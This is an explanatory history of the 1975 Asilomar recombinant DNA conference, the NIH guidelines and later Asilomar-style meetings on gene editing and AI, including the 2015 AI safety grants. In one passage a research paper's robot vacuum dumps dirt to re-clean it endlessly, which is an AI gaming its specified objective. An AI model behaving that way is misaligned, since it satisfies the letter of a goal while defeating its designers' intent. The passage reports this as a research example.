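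Cohen and Boyer also criticised how the meeting was run. Henry Bourne, who has written a book on the period, argues from their accounts that people were afraid to vote as they thought. Cohen was on the losing side, but the vote took place the morning after a lecture on the risk of being sued, so it is not a very good measure of private opinion. There was also pressure in the other direction. The organisers declined to publish at length the views of a working group that disagreed with the recommendations, and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky suspects that they did not want outsiders to see a split.

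### How the rules sorted experiments

*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the published statement, set out two principles. Scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. On that basis, the statement set out four levels of risk, each with its own precautions. NIH kept the four levels and named them P1 to P4.

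| NIH level | Conference's term | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal risk | Ordinary good practice on an open bench, with lab coats and no eating or smoking |
| P2 | Low risk | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, and a safety cabinet for work that throws up droplets |
| P3 | Moderate risk | A separate area with air flowing inwards, and all work with open vessels done in cabinets |
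| P4 | High risk | An isolated unit with airlocks, showers, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, and treatment of air and waste |

The scientists had almost no data on the hazards, so they ranked experiments largely by where the DNA came from. They rated work with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature as minimal risk, and work with DNA from cold-blooded animals as usually low risk. DNA from birds and mammals, especially primates, was moderate risk because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Participants agreed to defer experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous germs, genes for toxins, or more than 10 litres of culture that could make a harmful product.

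Brenner's idea became a second scale in the NIH rules. EK1 meant using *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory strain, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the new DNA. For EK2 and EK3, biologists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients it would not find in nature, and show that it could not survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required additional tests.

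Suppose that in late 1976 a biologist wanted to do the experiment Berg had abandoned and put a piece of SV40 into *E. coli*. Because the DNA came from an animal virus, NIH required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. A weaker bacterium could thus make up for a less secure laboratory. Once tests had shown that the copied piece contained no harmful part of the virus, the biologist could continue in a P3 laboratory with EK2 bacteria.

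The conference had been more lenient. Berg and colleagues would have allowed the first step under moderate-risk containment, roughly P3, with weakened bacteria. They would also have let biologists put a purified, harmless piece of the virus into existing strains at the same level. NIH said the conference had required only minimal containment for harmless pieces of SV40, but the published statement does not support that.

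The riskier experiments, though now permitted, remained halted in practice for some time after the moratorium formally ended. There were few P4 laboratories, and the advisory committee had to certify the weakened strains, some of which nobody had yet made.

### From a statement to a condition of funding

The advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended. It proposed that NIH use the Asilomar statement as temporary guidance, and NIH agreed. Many biologists thought the committee's first full draft, written at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975, was weaker than the statement. Berg and others who had been at Asilomar objected, 48 biologists signed a protest, and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* covered the dispute. A new subcommittee wrote a stricter version, and in December the full committee went through three rival drafts line by line and voted on each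 item. The conference mattered a good deal in this dispute because it had given critics a public standard to judge the draft against and had produced a group of eminent people who wanted to defend it.

Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director in July 1975, then held a public meeting with advisers who included ethicists, students and a federal judge. He released the guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they applied from that day to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, according to NIH (1976).

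The guidelines easily pass the test of wording. The four levels in both texts are weak evidence because they resemble existing federal categories for handling dangerous germs. The 10-litre limit is much better evidence because the number is arbitrary and both texts apply it to recombinant DNA that makes harmful products.

NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but a laboratory that broke its rules would lose its NIH grant or contract. Most biologists in the field depended on NIH money, so few could ignore the rules. NIH did not have the staff to inspect laboratories, so each university had to set up a committee to check proposed experiments, and NIH reviewers checked the plans again when they judged the grant application. The Congressional Research Service (1982) records that the rules at first applied only to research supported by NIH, and that other federal agencies later agreed to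 impose them on the scientists they funded.

NIH also considered what would happen if it did nothing. Scientists were following the Asilomar statement voluntarily, but there was no penalty for ignoring it, and NIH expected compliance to decline. NIH was defending its own decision, but its prediction seems right. Researchers who accept a restriction for a few months out of solidarity are less likely to accept it for years, as their rivals publish and their fear fades.

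The guidelines had "no legal effect" on private research, according to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a US government document. Companies followed them anyway, and Grace reports that they did so more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid an accident. From 1980 companies could register with NIH, and Talbot counted 51 that had done so by 1983. But their compliance was not entirely voluntary. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, had told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* even says that federal agencies "compelled" private laboratories to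 comply.

Some local governments were stricter than the NIH. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a seven-member review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. A few other cities, along with New York State and Maryland, also made the guidelines compulsory. The Cambridge review is modest evidence in favour of the rules, since board members with no career at stake examined them closely and mostly kept them.

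Fredrickson insisted on guidelines rather than regulations partly because guidelines are easier to change, and NIH changed them often. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some entirely. It also enlarged the advisory committee, which had begun as 14 scientists, to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. After that, NIH revised the rules about every three months until at least 1982. By 2015 the rules placed few constraints on recombinant DNA work.

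### Three meanings of success

Grace separates several questions about Asilomar that its admirers tend to treat as one. The conference clearly achieved its immediate aims. Scientists observed the moratorium, the meeting replaced it with recommendations, NIH adopted them, and laboratories followed the resulting rules. She cautions that such success is perhaps to be expected, because she chose these actions in hindsight for their importance.

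There was almost certainly no disaster for Asilomar to avert. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant strains in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated harm. Some people in 1975 thought the risk negligible, and they made the better forecast. The biologists who worried were not necessarily wrong to do so, because even a small chance of an epidemic can justify precautions, and scientists still disagree about whether those biologists should have known better.

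It is much harder to judge whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat. However, the specially weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its makers believed. The value of containment also depends on how dangerous the escaped germ is. If a germ gets out about once a month and precautions halve that rate, they halve the harm from a germ that causes a brief stomach ache, but they delay disaster by only about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation.

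It is also unclear whether these scientists would have stopped for good if the evidence had looked bad. They did ban a few experiments, but many of them mainly wanted to get back to work and keep outsiders from regulating them, and a significant minority held that nobody should ever restrict science. Several people involved noticed that their colleagues considered their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will accept a short delay and some expense, but very weak evidence that they would give up a promising field.

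The most solid benefit was better laboratory safety, which few people had set out to achieve. Many of the biologists who took up the new technique had trained as biochemists and did not know how to handle microbes safely. The rules forced them to learn, and Berg himself counts this improvement among the most important results.

### If the meeting had never happened

NIH would very probably have written rules without the conference. It had set up an advisory committee to devise guidelines four months earlier, because Berg's committee had asked it to in the letter of July 1974. The British ban also followed the letter. According to the Asilomar statement, national bodies in many countries were already drawing up codes of practice. If any one meeting was indispensable, it was probably the one-day meeting at MIT where eight people agreed to ask for a halt.

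Asilomar probably changed the content and timing of the rules. Talbot, who worked at NIH, credits it with the concept of biological containment, which allowed many experiments to go ahead in ordinary buildings. The conference also gave scientists recommendations to follow for the 16 months before NIH finished its guidelines. Otherwise, they would have had to extend the moratorium or let it lapse. Even with the recommendations in place, a colleague warned Fredrickson that scientists waiting for the guidelines were "close to mutiny". The meeting also helped spread similar rules abroad, although Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) argue in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that the European Molecular Biology Organization was a key actor in guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

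It is less clear what would have happened without the 1974 letter. In late 1972, officials at one NIH institute had begun to discuss limits on who could receive samples of a hybrid virus that worried its maker. Those discussions might have led to a wider policy, but more slowly, and perhaps only for particular materials.

The conference's effect on Congress is the hardest to judge. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone, and more than 100 witnesses testified, but no bill reached the floor of either house. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Grace's study, concludes that the conference "plausibly averted regulation". Many participants had hoped it would, and working guidelines must have made a law seem less urgent. But press coverage of Asilomar also did much to start the public debate that produced the bills. Berg thinks Congress lost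 interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products, which had little to do with the meeting. With public alarm and no guidelines, Congress would more likely than not have passed some kind of law, but it might not have noticed the subject for years if biologists had never raised the alarm.

### What made a halt possible

The moratorium covered only two kinds of experiment, and biologists who observed it could spend the time on other research. It had a natural end, because the letter announcing it also called for a meeting within months to review the matter. The people asking for it included those best placed to do the experiments, so they were giving something up themselves. The field was small enough for its leaders to know one another, and there was not yet much money to be made in it. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, doubts that scientists could reach such an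 agreement now, given stronger competition and commercial pressure.

NIH's control of funding, which is often added to this list, better explains why biologists later obeyed the guidelines than why they observed the halt, because NIH did not enforce the moratorium. Still, biologists who wanted future NIH grants had an obvious reason not to be caught defying a request that the National Academy of Sciences had endorsed.

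In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had held its own meeting on AI at Asilomar in 2017, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Two of the conditions of 1974 were roughly in place, since only a handful of companies could train such models and the proposed pause was short. But investors and customers funded these companies, and no single funder could cut them all off. Most of the signatories were not running the work they wanted to stop. A biologist in 1974 could switch to a different experiment, whereas training larger models was central to these companies' business. Although the letter called for shared safety rules, no official body was ready to write them, and no one had set a date for deciding whether training could resume.

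## Choosing who attends and what is discussed: the Asilomar format and its critics

The rules that NIH adopted in 1976 dealt with dangerous organisms escaping by accident, but not with biological weapons or altering human genes, because the biologists at Asilomar had not discussed either subject. The organisers had excluded both when they drew up the agenda and the guest list. Most people who have borrowed the format since then have tried to improve how the agenda is set, how guests are chosen, or both.

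### How the organisers filled the room in 1975

Paul Berg asked his fellow organisers and the chairs of the three working groups to suggest names, then sent them a list of about 150 scientists for comment. According to Peterson, they mostly suggested people they knew. Richard Novick, who chaired the plasmid group, recruited his fellow members of a task force on naming plasmids. The organisers did make some effort at balance. They invited scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric, because industrial production would involve the largest volumes. They also chose two of the chairs partly because both seemed open to forbidding some experiments.

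The organisers had less success with critics. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of the radical group Science for the People. Beckwith could not come and suggested a postdoctoral researcher from the group, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists. Berg and David Baltimore believed they had also invited Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who spoke out on social questions, but King said they had not.

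Matthew Meselson's absence is harder to explain. He had isolated the first restriction enzyme, a type of enzyme biologists used to cut DNA. He was also an expert on biological warfare and had helped bring about President Nixon's decision to give up American biological weapons. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) found no sign in Meselson's papers, or apparently in Berg's, that anyone had considered inviting him.

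Baltimore reminded the participants in his opening remarks that they would not discuss weapons, or whether anyone should do the research at all. Many people thought a recent treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, had largely dealt with weapons, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. But the treaty had not stopped the Soviet Union, which had signed it, from secretly expanding its weapons programme, though a discussion among biologists in California would have been very unlikely to uncover this.

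Berg knew about the ethical questions. The smaller Asilomar meeting of January 1973 had touched on them, and he had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about cloning and genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Shortly before the 1975 conference, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to remind him that Watson, Kass and others had wanted the public to start discussing the morality and politics of genetic engineering. The conference dealt instead with "the means, not the ends", in the words of the historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaigning website GMWatch (2025).

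### Berg's defence and the objection to it

Berg thought the conference succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about, according to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of the format. His explanation makes sense, because biologists who disagreed about how likely a bacterium was to escape could compromise on a stronger cabinet or a weaker strain, but no level of containment would have settled a disagreement about whether people should ever alter human embryos. Even with the narrow agenda, the organisers had doubted that the participants would agree on anything.

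Critics object to who chose the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky raised this objection early, and Ben Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who both study the politics of science, have since developed it. They argue that when experts define the problem as laboratory safety and then solve it, they also decide what everyone else may reasonably question. Objections on other grounds, such as who will own the technology or what it is for, then seem beside the point. Hurlbut says the model gets democracy wrong because citizens should decide together what a technology should do for them, rather than leave the decision solely to the people who stand to profit from it.

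There is some evidence that this happened. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a study of the German and American debates, finds that in the two years or so after the conference, Americans argued much less about the ethics of engineering human beings and much more about escaped germs and how to regulate research. But they also argued about how much say the public should have and how much freedom scientists deserved, so the conference did not simply close down debate. Human genetic engineering was a long way off in 1975, so interest in it might have faded anyway. The critics have a stronger case when they say the scientists left the question unanswered for their successors.

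### Wider guest lists, 2000 to 2018

Alexander Capron, a lawyer, was one of the few non-scientists at the 1975 conference. He recalls in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that his job was to warn the biologists how severely society would punish them if a germ escaped and hurt people. In 2000 he organised a reunion at Asilomar, which many of the original organisers attended along with philosophers, historians, ethicists and government officials.

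The participants, some of whom had run the 1975 meeting, concluded that its model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus. During the disputes over genetically modified food in the 1990s, scientists had assured people that the products were safe, but many objectors also cared about the commercial and social consequences. So many biologists now had money at stake that the public had less reason to trust them to govern themselves. Blue and Hogan write that the participants wanted to bring in a wider range of people and values.

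In March 2010 Margaret Leinen of the Climate Response Fund, a charity, brought more than 150 scientists and engineers to Asilomar to discuss geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Lawyers, environmentalists and disaster-relief workers came too, and the organisers kept the meeting open to avoid accusations of conspiracy. They widened the guest list much more than the agenda, which covered only guidelines for reducing the risks of experiments. They published recommendations that November, but no agency funded most of the field the way NIH funded American biology, so nobody could easily make them a condition of grants.

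Human genome editing was a harder test, because it raised the subject that Berg's committee had put aside. In January 2015, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it far easier to alter embryos, Berg helped organise a small meeting of scientists, lawyers and bioethicists in Napa, California. The participants strongly discouraged anyone from trying to produce a baby with edited genes. That December, the American, British and Chinese academies held a much larger summit in Washington, and its organisers wrote that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

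Capron thought that by then scientists should not be leading at all. In an article that May, which the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted, he wrote that "a group dominated by scientists is too self-interested and unrepresentative" for such questions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had told several American scientists about his plans. Some advised against it, but none raised a public alarm. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

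The 2015 meetings may still have had some effect despite the breach, since most researchers did hold back and almost unanimously condemned He. But the breach shows how much the 1974 moratorium had depended on the leading experimenters' support. By 2018 CRISPR was cheap and widespread, so a single scientist who disagreed with the norm, or thought he had met its conditions, could break it. The meetings had also set up no way for anyone to report a colleague who was about to do so. China made implanting edited embryos a crime from 2021, probably more because of He's experiment than because of either 2015 meeting.

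### The anniversary meeting of 2025

The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, in February 2025, tried to answer the critics. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that they brought about 300 people to Asilomar, including policymakers, social scientists, artists and 60 young leaders. They put biological weapons on the agenda, along with AI, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and the future of biotechnology.

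With so many people and subjects, they did not attempt a joint statement. Over the next three months, participants drafted and revised 27 documents called "entreaties". An entreaty needed the support of only 10 percent of attendees, or about 30 people, to be published. Some participants were frustrated that they had not got further, but the biologist Joff Silberg told Cernea Clark he thought of it as "the first leg of a relay race".

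The clearest agreement was on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, which might evade immune systems. According to a *Science* report quoted in slides published by the National Academies, nobody argued that the benefits of making it would outweigh the risks. Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, a critical commentary, says that no consensus emerged on AI, synthetic cells or dangerous pathogens. It also points out that mirror life may be a decade away, while laboratories already hold new human viruses that might start a pandemic. This pattern fits Berg's defence rather well, because mirror life is a narrow technical danger and hardly anyone has to give up current work to avoid it.

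Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) offers a different explanation of why the two meetings led to different results. The scientists of 1975 made a promise, which NIH could turn into a rule, whereas an entreaty asks other people to act without committing its signatories to anything. The contrast is useful, but it probably overstates the promise's importance. NIH acted in 1976 because it had already appointed a committee to write rules and needed something to put in them, and an official can adopt a well-drafted request as easily as a promise.

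One of the entreaties, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, is a fair test of this. It came from the AI group, chaired by Yana Bromberg, Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman. The participants had discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user put the data back and posted the altered model online. The AI group suggested restricting the most dangerous data in tiers, modelled on the laboratory safety levels that came out of the 1975 meeting. It also wanted companies that make DNA to order to use screening that could recognise harmful AI-designed sequences. In *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, Bromberg acknowledges that many of the safeguards under discussion did not yet exist or had not been properly tested.

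More than 100 researchers endorsed the call, and some of those who wrote or supported it then developed a version that a government could use. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of restriction for biological data. Most data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 4 would cover data on changes that make potentially pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computer and take away only results that someone had checked. The scheme depends on the assumption that a model needs this kind of data to become dangerous. Evo 2 became better at predicting human viruses when researchers trained it further on sequences from those viruses, which gives the assumption some support. But Bloomfield and colleagues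 concede that they will have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from raw sequences alone.

In December 2025 Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told a House subcommittee about the endorsement and asked Congress to have the White House science office draw up controls on data. Her testimony (Pannu, 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*) also cites a national commission on biotechnology that had backed such controls, so the idea did not depend on Asilomar. A further article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* with Imperiale and Altman among its authors. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing the data, but the abstract in *Science* mentions only their support for the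 entreaty, which is much looser. So far the meeting seems to have contributed mainly that list of supporters and an occasion for the authors to start. A Lawfare interview (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces the proposal's origins to the anniversary.

The US government has not adopted it. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, lists no federal rule that restricts biological data in tiers. The White House's July policy on high-risk research leaves out most purely computational work. A policy of 5 November does require scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. This resembles another of the entreaty's requests and, like the NIH rules, works through funding. But DNA companies had their own screening protocol long before the 2025 meeting, and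 many other people had asked for a requirement, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the meeting influenced the policy.

### The format applied to AI

The Future of Life Institute used Asilomar's name and location for its AI meeting in January 2017, which produced 23 principles. Blue and Hogan argue that the institute used the meeting to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority. They say this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination. They also object that the public had no say in the agenda and that people with a financial interest in AI were writing the rules for it. Berg himself had warned in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should act early, because once corporate scientists dominated a field "it will simply be too late".

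The charge that the institute serves industry is the weakest of the three. In 2023 it asked AI companies to pause the work they most wanted to do, and governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. A group trying to protect the companies' profits would be unlikely to ask for that. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the institute's letter exaggerated what the systems could do and distracted people from the companies' responsibility for them. Talk of superhuman AI may well have helped the companies sell their products, but that doesn't mean the institute was working for them.

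Blue and Hogan also contrast the speculative dangers of 2017 with the laboratory hazards of 1975, which they say scientists understood. But the biologists of 1975 had almost no data. They took precautions against an epidemic that nobody had shown to be possible, and most admirers of Asilomar think they were right to. Companies were already doing much of the leading research on AI by 2017, so a meeting without corporate guests could not have committed the people who would build the systems. If Berg was right that corporate involvement makes self-regulation hopeless, the remedy is for governments to make the rules, which is close to what Blue and Hogan want.

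Their complaint about the public is much harder to answer. They name several missing critics of AI, including Gebru and Joy Buolamwini. Some people on their list became well known only after January 2017, so an organiser could have innocently overlooked them. But the institute said it wanted AI to benefit everyone, and it could have found somebody to speak for people already harmed by automated systems.

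### The Senate's closed forums

The US Senate held its own AI meetings in 2023, and, unusually, elected politicians chose the guests. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 150 people took part. The first forum had about two dozen guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Schumer also invited union leaders, civil rights leaders and researchers such as Deborah Raji, who had documented bias in AI systems.

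Schumer kept out the press and the public, and senators attending could not question the guests aloud. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to the secrecy, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to attend. Secrecy may have made the guests franker, but it also prevented voters from knowing who had persuaded whom. Afterwards Schumer reported that he had asked everyone at the first forum whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that every hand went up. Guests as different as a union president and Elon Musk were unlikely to agree on much more, but this agreement gave Congress almost nothing to write into a law.

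The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the roadmap. Its most specific recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. That figure came from a national commission's 2021 report, not from the forums, and Congress's budgets for 2025 and 2026 fell far short of it. The senators left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees.

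The Take It Down Act of May 2025 is the best candidate for a law that followed from the roadmap. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The four senators had supported action on such images, and Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill a month after the roadmap appeared. But Cruz and Klobuchar were not among the four, and they credited teenage victims of faked nude pictures with prompting them. Congress would probably have passed something similar without the forums. As of November 2026, it had not passed any law giving an agency wide powers over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Schumer also lost control of the Senate's agenda when the Republicans took the majority in January 2025, so the forums' design was not the only reason they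 failed to produce laws.

### Breadth of people and breadth of questions

The 2025 organisers invited more kinds of people and also asked them about many more topics. The wider agenda probably did more to rule out a joint statement, so a broad group might still reach one if the agenda were narrower. But a narrow guest list doesn't guarantee action, as the 1972 meeting of computer scientists at Lake Como showed.

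The lay review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the best evidence that ordinary people can agree on a technical matter. It was a small group with months, rather than days, to answer the single question of whether Harvard and MIT could do certain experiments in the city, and on what terms. The biologists at Asilomar had not allowed themselves to ask whether such experiments should be permitted at all. The board is only one case, and its members worked from the Asilomar recommendations and the NIH guidelines, so it shows that a lay group can check experts' rules but not that it could have written them.

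The variety of guests at the 2025 anniversary meeting did not satisfy people outside it. GMWatch (2025) reports that groups campaigning on farming, pesticides and genetics published a statement against the meeting. Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds attended on a grant and subtitled her account "Move fast, don't ask questions" (*The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, 2025). An African participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter enjoyed the meeting but noted being one of only a few Africans there. The organisers had chosen the guests and the themes, and critics value some power over the decision more than an invitation to speak.

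In 2018, Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed an alternative, a global observatory for gene editing that would gather a much wider range of views on what the technology is for. The observatory's 2025 summit brought together people from different disciplines and parts of the world, and ended with calls for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025*. That answers the complaint about narrow questions better than any of the Asilomar meetings did. But governments would have to adopt the charter, and the observatory has no more power to make them do so than the 27 entreaties have.

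## Turning a meeting into research programmes and grants

A meeting that recommends research depends less on governments than one that recommends rules, because anyone with enough money can fund research. Elon Musk attended the Future of Life Institute's first conference on AI, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, and within days promised the institute $10 million for the kind of research the participants wanted. The AAAI panel of 2008–09 led more slowly to a Stanford University study planned to last a hundred years. A 2025 conference in Singapore produced a list of priorities for AI safety research, but apparently no funding.

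### San Juan, January 2015

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded the institute with four others the year before. One of them, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, paid for the conference. The organising committee could vouch for the new charity to leading AI researchers, whom it might otherwise have struggled to attract. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the committee included the three founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google had bought in 2014. It also included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the field's standard textbook, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel.

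About 80 people attended, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The guests included economists, lawyers, Google's general counsel and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had warned the year before that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. There was one session each on economics, on law and ethics, on how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Musk spoke in the last of these. The organisers left more than two hours free each afternoon for talk on the beach.

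The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. This is stricter than the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. The organisers wanted candour, and the headlines that followed the AAAI panel had given researchers reason to be wary of the press. Many speakers later let the institute post their slides.

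There is no independent record of the discussion. Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed an open letter on the subject by the end. But the organisers had chosen the guests, several of whom had worked on AI risk for years, so the signatures don't show that the meeting changed anyone's mind.

### The letter and the research priorities

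The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and endorsed a longer paper on what this might involve. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted that paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), with input from the participants, and describe it as a natural continuation of efforts such as the AAAI panel.

The most technical part of the paper divides robustness into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity means making sure that meeting those requirements doesn't lead to unwanted behavior. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it can dump the same dirt and clean it up again forever. It would pass verification because it does what the designer specified, but it would fail on validity because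 the designer should have asked for a clean floor. Security means stopping outsiders from tampering with the system, and control means letting people step in if something goes wrong while it is running.

Russell and colleagues then ask what would change if machines surpassed people at most mental tasks. Verification, for example, gets harder if a system can rewrite itself. An obvious safeguard would be for the system to prove that its new version is as reliable as the old one, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, rules out the most straightforward way to do this.

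"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" did not try to settle how likely superintelligent machines were. It argued that a non-negligible chance of building them was enough to justify a modest research budget, just as people buy home insurance without expecting a fire. This avoided the disagreement that had occupied the AAAI panel, since a researcher could think an intelligence explosion very unlikely and still sign the accompanying open letter.

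The paper also covered unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and explicitly presented its examples as an incomplete list. This breadth must have helped the letter collect more than 8,000 signatures. But applicants could argue that almost any decent project on AI and society fit the priorities, which made them less useful for deciding what to fund.

### Where Musk's money went

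The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had helped organise the conference and listed Musk as an adviser (CSER, 2015), announced his gift on 15 January. Most of it would pay for technical research, and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and policy. By the end of March the institute had about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million (Tegmark, 2015, *AI grant results*). Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter of applicants to send full proposals by 17 May, and the institute announced 37 winners on 1 July.

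Roughly one applicant in eight got a grant. The winners were to share about $7 million over three years, about 7 percent of what applicants had requested. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000 of the total. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) mentions projects to teach AI what people prefer, build a system that can explain its decisions, and keep intelligent weapons under human control. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy research under Bostrom. Many others were much smaller. AI Impacts received $49,310, which Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected to support one part-time researcher for a year.

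The fullest assessment is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), published about a year and a half after the projects began. By then the institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These figures measure activity, but not the quality of the work or whether grantees would have done it anyway.

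Open Philanthropy's staff tried to judge that themselves. They thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly, and the staff thought these would probably not have happened without the grants. Eight grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members already worried about AI, and the staff thought these eight recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. They thought much the same of at least some of the six policy and strategy projects, and would probably not have funded any of the six directly.

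The assessment is hardly independent. Daniel Dewey, who made many of these judgements, had helped draft the research priorities and run the grant competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff read the text before publication. These ties gave the assessors reason to be generous, which makes their modest count more believable. They had low confidence in it, though, because they had not studied the projects in depth.

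They had become more worried that applicants would present their existing plans as safety research. This is common when a new subject gets funding, and a broad list of priorities makes it worse. The small grants may have added to the problem. Many of the three-year projects got about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy reckoned was less than the cost of one graduate student, and few professors would change direction for that amount.

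The letter may also have reached a government funder. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), contacted Russell partly because of it. Russell then argued for including language similar to the institute's in an NSF call for proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves. This account is second-hand, though more specific than most claims of this kind. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link with a Pentagon programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence.

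### How much credit the conference deserves

Worry about AI was spreading before the Puerto Rico conference. Bostrom's book appeared in the summer of 2014. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, and in October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. So the conference can't have first persuaded him to worry, and he might well have given money to somebody in 2015 without it.

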